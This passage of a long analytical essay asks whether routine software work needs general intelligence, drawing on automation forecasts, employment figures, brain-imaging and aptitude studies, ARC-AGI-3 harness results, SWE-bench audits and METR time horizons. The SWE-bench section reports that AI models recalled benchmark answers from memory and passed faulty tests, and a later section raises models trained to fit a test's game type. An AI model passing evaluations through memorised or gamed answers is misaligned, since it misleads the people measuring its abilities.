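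It's also unclear which side of the present dispute this supports. Bar-Hillel was wrong that no machine could have enough everyday knowledge. But the systems that translate best learned from text about nearly everything, and they can also write essays and programs. Someone who thinks good translation needs broad intelligence could reply that good translation arrived along with fairly broad systems. The same reply doesn't work for chess, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

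Optimists about self-driving cars were wrong about both the date and the scope. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. Brin's date was off by only a few years if a ride in one service area counts, but by much more if the cars must be able to drive wherever a human can. Waymo's cars operate in areas the company has chosen and mapped, and staff can advise them remotely in ambiguous situations.

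Simon had described this way of making a task easier in 1960. As Langlois recounts, Simon saw that designers can help a machine cope with a complicated environment either by making the machine adaptable or by simplifying the environment. Langlois's example is crossing the American continent. The early explorers walked and climbed, which people can do on almost any ground. The railway companies laid tracks, and locomotives did far better than walkers wherever there was a track.

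A software company can also make its code easier for an agent to work on by writing thorough tests, recording its billing rules and keeping the code tidy. A fairly narrow agent might then handle most tickets. Whether this would refute the claim that software development requires general intelligence depends on how much preparation people have to do. A company that prepares its code once, and would have done much the same for new human employees, has not made the task much smaller. If a person has to prepare every ticket separately, that person is still doing part of the routine work.

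### Promises of an end to programming

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas explained why he did not believe automatic programming would produce reliable software for a planned American missile defence system. People had been promising automatic programming for as long as he had worked in computing, and each time the phrase had meant something different. In a paper from the 1940s, Saul Gorn concluded that it was feasible. Programmers then fed programs into computers on punched paper tape, and Gorn's system, which would now be called an assembler, would let them write a short code such as CLA and have the computer punch the holes. Later the phrase meant compilers for languages such as FORTRAN. Parnas concluded that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time.

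| Tool | What it automated | What people still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblers | Turning short codes into the machine's own format | Choose every machine instruction |
| FORTRAN and other compiled languages | Turning formulas and steps into machine instructions | Work out the steps |
| COBOL | Much of the low-level work of business programs, using English-like commands | State each business procedure exactly |
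| Fourth-generation languages of the 1980s | Building standard forms, reports and database queries | Decide what the forms and reports should contain, and program anything unusual |

Parnas argued that if a person tells such a tool what steps the program should take, writing that description is already programming. If the description says only what the result should be, the tool has to find the steps itself, and Parnas thought the resulting programs were usually "woefully inefficient". He also argued that people make mistakes in descriptions just as they do in programs, and that nobody had enough information to write a trustworthy description for missile defence.

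The inefficiency is much less of a problem for language models, which can turn an informal request into an ordinary program because they have learned from many existing programs. Parnas's point about mistakes in the description still applies. But he also observed that deciding what software should do is easy only for people who have built a similar system before. His scepticism is therefore less relevant to routine work, which by definition resembles earlier work, than to missile defence, where nobody had experience.

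COBOL's designers wanted a business language close to English that inexperienced programmers could use, according to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers" (2026)*, a blog post by a computer science teacher. When the language was designed in 1959 and 1960, some people hoped that managers would be able to read the programs, or even write them. Managers still don't write COBOL, but the post says the language brought people into programming who would never have called themselves programmers.

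In the 1960s, Simon made the bolder forecast that the programming occupation was far more likely to become extinct than all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves. In 1960 he also predicted that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in much less than 25 years. Langlois points out that Simon treated the effect on jobs as a separate question. Even if computers became better than people at everything, Simon expected employers to use them where their advantage was largest. If they were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, the share of bookkeepers in the workforce would fall and the share of stenographers would rise.

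By 1986, Simon was asking a more modest question in *Whether Software Engineering Needs to be Artificially Intelligent*, namely which responsibilities a system could take over and which people would have to keep. He noted that compilers do not solve the problem of starting from a situation that nobody has yet structured. He thought that software engineers would have to work with AI researchers or reinvent AI themselves. This is closer to the necessity claim than his earlier forecast was, although needing AI is not the same as needing general intelligence.

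Meanwhile, companies were selling products that were supposed to make programming unnecessary. The blog post mentions two examples from 1981. James Martin published a book called *Application Development Without Programmers*, and a small British company released The Last One, which asked users to choose from menus and then wrote a program in BASIC. Its creator meant the name literally, as the last program a person would need to write. A press release from Higher Order Software promised that developers using its tool USE.IT would only have to draw up specifications on a graphics terminal, and that the tool would check them for logical errors and generate the code and documentation automatically. Even if the tool worked perfectly, somebody would still have to produce the specifications.

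In 1987 the Israeli newspaper Maariv called programming a profession with no future. A specialist told the paper that new languages and program generators had halved development time, and that fewer American students were choosing computer science. Visual Studio Magazine's column *Guest Opinion* (2005) predicted that programmers would matter less and less as automation spread, but gave no date by which to test this. *Soon, The Only Tech Jobs Will Be Design Or Data* (Mcafee, 2017) described a friend's more definite view that user experience design and data science would be the only jobs left in application development "in the very near future".

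### What happened to the jobs

American employment figures in the blog post show why such predictions can seem half right. In these figures, computer programmers mostly write code to someone else's design, while software developers also work out what to build. In 2000 there were about 700,000 of each. By 2019 the number of programmers had fallen to 425,000 and the number of developers had risen to 1.71 million, so the combined total grew by about half, from 1.4 million to 2.1 million.

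Some of that change may reflect new job titles, and the post's later figure of 121,200 programmers in 2024 seems to come from a different series, so it can't simply extend the trend. Still, the figures don't show an occupation disappearing. They fit the post's explanation that each tool automated chores while people kept deciding what programs should do. The post's author accepts that language models write code in a way no earlier tool could, and admits that the prediction of more work for people may be completely wrong.

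The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly explains the growth by demand. As software became easier to make, it became cheaper, and people wanted much more of it. Windows spared most programmers from writing code to control printers and disks, and website builders let people without training publish pages, but both created new things to program. O'Reilly's arithmetic amounts to

change in the number of programmers = change in the amount of work wanted ÷ change in each programmer's output.

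If AI makes programmers ten times as productive, the world needs twice as many of them when it wants 20 times as much programming, and half as many when it wants only five times as much. O'Reilly expects demand to keep growing, but he accepts that employment starts to fall once people have as much of a product as they want.

The formula also assumes that more programming needs more programmers. This was true of every tool in the table. A compiler, for example, can't do anything until somebody writes a program for it to translate. That assumption would fail for a system that completed whole tickets without help, since a company could meet extra demand by running more copies of it. Past growth in employment is therefore good evidence about tools that help programmers, but much weaker evidence about a system that could replace them.

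The record of promises is even weaker evidence on whether software work needs general intelligence. COBOL and The Last One failed to replace programmers, but neither had a serious chance of completing a request with gaps like those in the cancellation ticket. They were about as likely to fail whether or not a better narrow system was possible.

### How the cases got onto the list

Newell observed in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that AI advances by taking on one task after another, and that one could write its history as a map of the tasks its systems performed successfully. Such a history would make claims that a task needs general intelligence look worse than they are. A narrow system can refute such a claim at any time by performing the task, but no comparable demonstration can confirm one until general intelligence exists, and even then somebody would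 have to rule out a narrower method. People treat the tasks that narrow systems still can't perform as work not yet done, not as evidence for such claims.

One participant in an online discussion of programmers' jobs held that programming was certainly AGI-complete and that good self-driving cars possibly were. The participant reasoned that anything a machine does before AGI arrives was never AGI-complete, so no earlier success could warn that AGI was near. This is consistent, but it means that people can only tell in hindsight which tasks were AGI-complete. If everyone had quietly dropped chess from the category in 1997, the doubters would appear never to have been wrong.

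The list of failed promises to replace programmers has the opposite bias, because its compilers looked for failed predictions about an occupation that had survived. A list covering all occupations would include some that machines did take over. Langlois mentions telephone switchboard operators, whose work passed to automatic switches maintained by technicians and later programmers. A complete list would also include more systematic forecasts, such as Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates for hundreds of occupations.

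The cases are also not independent, because one very confident man, Simon, accounts for a large part of the optimists' bad record. He made the ten-year chess forecast and the 1960 forecast about organisations and the extinction of programmers. In 1965 he also wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

### Does chess resemble an occupation?

John McCarthy, another founder of AI, wrote that chess requires "certain intellectual mechanisms and not others" (quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*). Chess has fixed rules, a clear definition of checkmate, and a board that both players can see in full. A program can therefore simulate millions of moves and compute the exact position each would produce. A software ticket, by contrast, often leaves the aim partly open, and the effects of a change may depend on customers and on other companies'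 systems.

Langlois describes people in organisations as buffers between an untidy world and processes that need tidy input. A professor, for example, turns a complicated essay into a letter grade that the registrar's office can record. Developers do something similar when they turn "let customers cancel a scan" into definite rules about payment and partial results. Chess needs no such buffer because its rules already make the input tidy.

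So chess is a poor model for the cancellation ticket, but a better one for the parts of software work that a machine can test.

### How far to move

A simple way to turn a short record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If claims of some kind have come true *s* times in *n* cases, the chance that the next one is true is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With no cases, the rule gives 1/2. It assumes that the cases are comparable and that nobody selected them by outcome, so here it can only give rough limits.

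Chess is the one clear failure among claims that a task needs general intelligence, which gives such claims a 1/3 chance of being true. Counting translation and driving as failures too would lower that to 1/5, but the best translation systems are not narrow, and driverless cars do a reduced version of the original task. Even 1/3 is probably too low, because the record could hardly have contained a confirmed case. A reasonable adjustment is to divide the odds of the necessity claim by somewhere between one and two. Someone who starts at 50% would end up between 33% and 50%, and someone who starts at 70% between 54% and 70%. Anyone who already had Deep Blue in mind when choosing a starting probability should not adjust it, because that would count the same evidence twice.

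Promises that programmers will soon be unnecessary have a worse record. If the hopes for COBOL, Simon's extinction forecast, Martin's book, The Last One, the Maariv article and the 2017 prediction count as six separate failures, the next such promise has a 1/8 chance, or about 13%, of coming true. Treating them as a single promise, repeated about tools with the same weakness, raises the chance to 1/3. The choice between six cases and one changes the answer more than any individual case does. Either figure is only a starting point, and measurements of what current systems can do with real software should soon outweigh it.

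## Whether programming skill depends on general ability, in people and in AI models

Another way to test the necessity claim is to check whether programming skill goes together with general ability, as it should if software work needs general intelligence. Researchers have studied which parts of the brain people use to read code, who learns to program fastest, and whether AI models that code well also do well at other tasks. Programming skill and general ability mostly do go together, but they could also do so if the necessity claim were false.

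### Reading code in a brain scanner

Many demanding tasks, including arithmetic, logic and holding things in memory, activate the same network in the frontal and parietal lobes, which neuroscientists call the multiple demand system. A separate network, mostly on the left side of the brain, responds to language. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues, 2020) used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood, to find out which of the two networks responds to code.

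In the scanner, 24 adults read short programs in Python, and 19 read programs in ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children. They predicted what each program would do, and also solved equivalent problems written in ordinary sentences. Predicting a program's output requires reading the code and then carrying out its steps mentally. The sentence problems require the same steps, so any extra brain response to the code comes from reading it.

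The multiple demand system responded more strongly to code than to sentences, by 1.03 for Python and 1.38 for ScratchJr in the statistical model's units. Its response to Python code also exceeded its response to a list of made-up words by 2.17. Roughly half of that difference therefore came from reading the code, and the rest from working out the problem. The language system responded about 1 unit more weakly to code than to sentences in both experiments. Ivanova and colleagues found no part of the multiple demand system that specialised in code.

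Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, scanned the brains of 15 programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. The programmers read five-line Python functions and, for comparison, scrambled versions of the same functions. They also did tasks in logic, algebra and language, and a simple attention task, picking the odd digit out of three. Brain activity for code overlapped most with activity for logic. Its overlap with the attention task was low and not statistically different from its overlap with language.

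The two teams therefore agree that reading code mostly doesn't rely on the language system. Ivanova and colleagues instead emphasise a system that people use for almost any hard task, while Liu and colleagues emphasise a narrower part of that system, which people also use for formal symbols. The samples are small and the comparison tasks differ, so it's hard to tell how much the teams really disagree.

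Both experiments used tiny programs, and neither required participants to write code, find a fault or ask a customer what they wanted, as a software ticket might. Most participants in the first study had only a few years of experience, and Ivanova and colleagues allow that people who program for a living might develop specialised brain areas for code.

Even a perfect study of this kind would show how people program but couldn't establish what programming requires. For example, Ivanova and colleagues located the multiple demand system in each participant by having them memorise the positions of eight squares on a grid, which a computer can do without intelligence.

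### Who learns to program, and who does it well

Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues (2020), in *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, followed 36 adults with no programming experience through ten 45-minute sessions of an online Python course. The learners had already taken a range of mental tests. One measured fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, by having people complete abstract visual patterns. At the end of the course, each learner wrote a program to play Rock-Paper-Scissors, which three raters scored, and took a multiple-choice test on Python. The correlations were as follows:

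| Ability measured beforehand | Speed of learning | Quality of the program | Knowledge of Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Aptitude for foreign languages | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Numeracy | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Updating of working memory | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

Fluid reasoning accounts for about half of the variation in program quality, because the square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common (0.71² ≈ 0.50). When Prat and colleagues put all the predictors into one analysis, fluid reasoning and working memory together explained an average of 34% of the variation in the three outcomes, compared with 17% for language aptitude and 2% for numeracy.

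Language aptitude may seem surprising here, because the language system responds so little to code. Ivanova and colleagues raise one possible explanation, that language helps people learn to program even though they don't need it to read code afterwards.

The 0.71 correlation comes from only 36 people, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.84. The participants also had less than eight hours of training, and fluid reasoning may matter more for beginners than for experienced programmers.

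In 1980 the psychologists Frank Schmidt, Ilene Gast-Rosenberg and John Hunter combined earlier studies of working programmers who had taken the Programmer Aptitude Test, a set of number series, figure puzzles and arithmetic problems. After correcting for unreliable supervisor ratings and for employers having hired mostly high scorers, they estimated that scores correlated with job performance at about 0.7. Psychologists still argue about such corrections. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined the evidence across many occupations and estimated the correlation between mental ability and job performance at about 0.31, compared with 0.51 in an influential earlier estimate.

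People with more general ability tend to be better programmers. They also tend to be better at chess, which Deep Blue mastered without general ability. In a 2016 review, Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between fluid reasoning and chess skill. The correlation for programming is much higher, which could support the claim that software development requires general intelligence. But people all learn with human brains and limited time, while a language model learns from far more code than any person could read, so it may not need whatever helps some beginners do better than others.

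The studies of people should slightly raise confidence that programming needs general ability. They could have counted against the claim by showing that people with very little general ability regularly become excellent programmers, and they didn't. The support is only slight because the same kind of evidence would have suggested that chess and mental arithmetic need general ability, and computers do both without it.

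### A general factor among AI models

Researchers can look for a general factor among AI models in much the same way as Spearman did among people, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* applies the idea to 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks. A common method is principal component analysis:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that they all have the same average and spread.
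2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
3. Find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. This is the first component. If all its weights have the same sign, it works as a measure of general ability.
4. Find the weighted sum that captures most of the variation left over, and so on.
5. Do the same with random numbers, and ignore any component no larger than the random ones.

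In the simplest case, *k* benchmarks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, and the first component's share of the total variation is

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the first principal component would account for about 75% of the variation.

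Epoch's median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The second figure better indicates how closely coding tracks other fields, though it covers all kinds of categories, not just coding. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank in another field nearly as well as its rank on a second coding benchmark.

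There may also be a smaller second component. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes it as a tendency for models to be good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps by itself, but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. "Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models. Coding agents do this kind of many-step work, so the component would suggest that skill at it can be partly separate from other abilities. But the component was only slightly larger than one would expect from random numbers.

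Analyses of AI models differ in how many factors they find. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while a study by Ilić the same year found one. The blog suggests that the choice of benchmarks partly explains the difference. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set.

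A bigger difficulty is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose one old model scores 10 on coding and 20 on puzzles, and another scores 20 and 10. Two new models score 80 and 90, and 90 and 80. Within each generation, the better coder is worse at puzzles, but across all four models the correlation between coding and puzzle scores is 0.96. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period show inflated correlations for this reason, and gives METR's time horizons as an example.

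The choice of models also matters. Nearly all of them are large language models that developers trained on text about a wide range of subjects and then tried to improve at a wide range of tasks. Specialised programs such as chess engines aren't tested on unrelated tasks such as law exams. If developers had also built many specialised programs, the table would contain systems that were excellent at one task and very poor at the rest, and the general factor would be smaller. Its size therefore partly reflects what developers have chosen to build.

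### Games without instructions

A system that is good at software but bad at a fair test of general intelligence would be better evidence. In spring 2026 there seemed to be one. METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, meaning it could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The same model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). No other company's model did better when the test came out.

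ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player makes a move, sees what changed, and moves again. The controls are at most five action keys, an undo key and a way to select a cell. The player has to work out even what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on very basic ideas, such as objects persisting and colliding. To keep the games distinct, the designers looked for pairs that a single program could solve in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. Such pairs were probably too similar. They also wanted random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, except for some easy opening levels.

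A player's score depends on the number of moves as well as on winning. For each completed level, up to a cap,

score = (moves in the human baseline ÷ moves the AI made)².

If the human baseline is 10 moves and the AI takes 100, it gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. A system that completed only the first level of each such game, as efficiently as the human baseline, would score about 6.7%, which is more than ten times what Opus 4.6 scored.

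This fits Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning because he helped design the test. But the test measures efficiency only by the number of moves, so computation between moves doesn't lower the score. By September, running GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, on the 55 games in one of the test's private sets cost about $26,000, or around $475 a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of a human attempt at about $13 before bonuses.

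ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but not every person solved all of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two completed every level. The human baseline for each level comes only from people who finished that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A score of 0.50% is therefore extremely low by human standards, but the fair comparison is with about 48%, not 100%.

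### What the harness changes

A language model needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness sends the model the grid, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play is included in its input.

ARC Prize wanted a very plain harness so that its scores would reflect the model rather than human ingenuity. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tried them on the other public games. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The researchers had evidently supplied a strategy that worked for some games and not others.

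OpenAI objected that the plain harness also discarded the model's reasoning. Its engineers found this when they investigated the poor results of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it with its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

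| Player | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain | Private | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Plain | Private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Plain | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Keeps reasoning | Public | 38.3% |
| Average human tester (OpenAI's estimate) | None | Public | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Plain | Private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Keeps reasoning | Private | 99.9% |

The private games are harder than the public ones, so scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable. The harness can affect scores more than how long the model thinks. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" in the harness that keeps the model's reasoning, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the plain one. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%,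 which came from different harnesses.

ARC Prize now reports both results. It considers the plain harness the fair way to compare companies' models, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That may be right, but the plain harness is less suited to comparing the games with coding. OpenAI says that it uses the same two settings in Codex, its coding agent. Comparing a test that removes a model's memory of its own reasoning with coding tasks where the model keeps it will exaggerate the gap between learning and coding. Letting a model remember its thoughts doesn't give it a strategy, and the human testers remembered their own thoughts too.

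### What the spring gap was evidence for

Unless ARC-AGI-3 measures general intelligence and METR's tasks represent routine software work, the results for Opus 4.6 are not a counterexample to the claim that software development requires general intelligence.

The test measures something that general intelligence ought to include, because a person who could never work out the rules of a simple new game would seem to lack an important ability. But the harness makes failure harder to interpret, because it may have caused some of Opus 4.6's trouble by making the model forget things. Tripling 0.50% would still leave a very low score, but OpenAI's experiment was on its own model, and other models might not gain by the same factor.

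METR's tasks are also a problem because they come with clear instructions and automatic grading, which much of the cancellation ticket lacks. Success on half of the tasks of a given length is also well below what an employer would accept, though models succeed more often on shorter tasks.

One can put rough numbers on this with the method from the earlier worked example. That example assumed that tests wrongly fail 5% of generally intelligent systems, which made the result ten times likelier if the necessity claim was false. Suppose that the doubts about the harness raise the figure to 30%, and leave the other assumptions alone. If the necessity claim is false, the chance that the system fails the test is

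0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.625,

which is only about 2.1 times 0.30, the chance if the claim is true. Someone who started out 50% confident in the claim would drop to about 32%. If they also thought there was only an even chance that METR's tasks represent routine work, they would end up about halfway between 32% and 50%, at roughly 41%. The spring gap was real evidence against the claim, but a long way from a refutation.

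There is another explanation of the gap that needs only one general ability. Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a single capability scale by fitting an S-shaped curve to each. In its simplest form, the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*c* − *d*))),

where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is the steepness of the curve. Take a coding test with a difficulty of 140 and a puzzle test with a difficulty of 160, both with a steepness of 0.5 (all invented numbers). A model with a capability of 150 would score 99% on coding and 0.7% on puzzles. One with a capability of 161 would score 62% on the puzzles. The gap for the first model looks like two separate abilities, but it comes from one ability and two levels of difficulty.

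This would let a defender say that software work needs general intelligence, but less of it than the games do. That position is consistent, but if METR's tasks do represent routine work, that work would need no more general intelligence than Opus 4.6 had when it could barely finish an opening level. Nobody could then argue that programmers' jobs are safe until machines learn new things as well as people do.

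### After Astra

If Opus 4.6 really combined professional skill at software with almost no ability to learn new games this spring, then that combination is possible. Higher scores from later models, such as Astra's 62.7% in September, don't change that.

But the rise from under 1% to over 60% in about six months makes it more plausible that the spring models were already close to being able to play, and that small deficits in memory or planning had hidden this. It also means that the best current models can't serve as counterexamples on this test. Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the harness that keeps its reasoning. If it now completes ordinary tickets, a defender can cite its ARC-AGI-3 results as evidence that it has general intelligence.

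Critics reply that Astra may have learned the type of game rather than how to learn. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how this could happen. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes that something like this, deliberate or not, happened with the first two versions of its test. Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colours while solving one of those puzzles, although nobody had given it the numbering. The private games in the third version differ from the public ones to make such training harder, but Astra's score alone can't show how OpenAI trained it.

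Even with a clean score, people could disagree about whether Astra has general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that people may look back on Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals while the real world is open-ended. Anyone who agrees with ARC Prize could hold that Astra lacks general intelligence, but they would have to name another test that it fails.

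A test less like programming would also help. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for open-source entries to a small language model that plays the games by writing and running Python. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a small set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding a route, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. A high score may therefore partly reflect coding skill, and that alone could make coding and ARC-AGI-3 scores rise together. The spring gap doesn't have this problem, because Opus 4.6 failed the games despite being good at code.

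Rerunning Opus 4.6 on the private games, this time with a harness that keeps its reasoning, would be fairly cheap and could settle part of the argument. If the model still scored around 1%, the original harness would no longer be a good explanation for the low score, and the spring gap would be stronger evidence. If it scored near the average human tester, that would show the gap was never large.

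## What AI systems have programmed in tests and large projects

Coding tests and large projects are more direct evidence about software work than brain scans or puzzle games. Tests compare many AI models on the same tasks, but they include only tasks that someone has found a way to score. Large projects are closer to real work, but each happens only once, and the person who reports on it usually also ran it.

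### Scoring a fix automatically

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of reported issues that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source projects written in Python. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring:

1. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix.
2. It changes the code without seeing the tests that will judge the change.
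3. The evaluators run two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other passed before the fix and should still pass, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything else.
4. The system gets credit only if every test passes.

The tests for each SWE-bench problem were written for one particular fix, so some of them reject other good fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, to find out whether the slowdown was due to the models' limits or to flaws in the problems.

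Most of the 59.4% of problems that the audit found faulty had one of two defects. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the issue didn't specify. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the issue, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem didn't describe. For example, one original fix addressed three separate issues and the tests covered all three, but the problem described only one.

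This explains much of the slowdown. About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. If nobody could pass them without already knowing the answer, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already scored 81%.

Some models had memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required an option named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning mentioned from memory that the project had added an option of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, instead.

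OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. At that rate, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

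OpenAI looked for underspecified tasks, among other faults. The descriptions of these tasks leave out something that the tests require. Removing them from a benchmark is right, because a model can't ask anyone what was meant. But real tickets are often underspecified, and people who think software work needs general intelligence often say that working out what is wanted is the hard part. OpenAI notes that the original issues came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. A good automatic benchmark has to leave those exchanges out, so even a perfect score would show only that a system can make changes that somebody else has described clearly.

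### What maintainers would accept

The necessity claim is about work that the team would accept, which requires more than passing tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures the difference. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. The changes addressed 95 issues and came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from 2025.

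The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years before. This time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore adjusted the models' results:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of the model's changes that maintainers accepted ÷ 0.68.

A model with 34% of its changes accepted would have an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

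Maintainers rejected many changes for poor code quality, such as code that was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The acceptance rate hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many more of the failures were due to code quality alone.

METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do, and later models may do better. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after a review. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. The issues were small, with an average human fix of about 17 lines, so the study provides little evidence about larger changes.

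METR had maintainers judge whether 31 AI changes that failed the tests, covering 27 issues, deserved to pass. They would have accepted a failed change for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which examined whether the tests could reject a correct solution, because a model can write bad code for a problem that also has an unfair test. METR's sample is also small.

The result for human fixes is equally important to the necessity claim. If experienced maintainers reject about a third of the fixes that their own projects once accepted, "a standard the team would accept" is imprecise. A demonstration that an AI system can do routine work should include human changes in the same blind review to show how many rejections are normal.

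### Measuring tasks by their length

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR times people on a range of tasks, or estimates the time where it has no measurement, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*s*),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *s* is the steepness, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the success rate is exactly one half when *t* equals *h*.

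A model with a 12-hour horizon may still be unreliable on tasks that take less than 12 hours. If *s* is 1 (an invented value), the model would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, 95% of the time on 38-minute tasks, and 99% of the time on seven-minute tasks. The company in the earlier example, which needed to be 95% sure of a change to its billing system, could give this model only jobs that take 38 minutes or less.

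According to *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post by a METR employee on Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. The set had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To estimate the 50% point, METR needs many tasks that the model usually fails. With only a few, one more success or failure can change the estimate a lot. Human times for the longest tasks are also often guesses. METR therefore considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable and gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

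It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. The Planned Obsolescence post points out that splitting a one-hour debugging job among several people doesn't help, because each step depends on the one before, while a month-long project usually splits into pieces that people can work on at the same time. On this view, a year of programming takes a long time because it contains many shorter tasks, like a school test with a hundred short sums. An AI system that could reliably do two-week tasks might then manage projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work for others.

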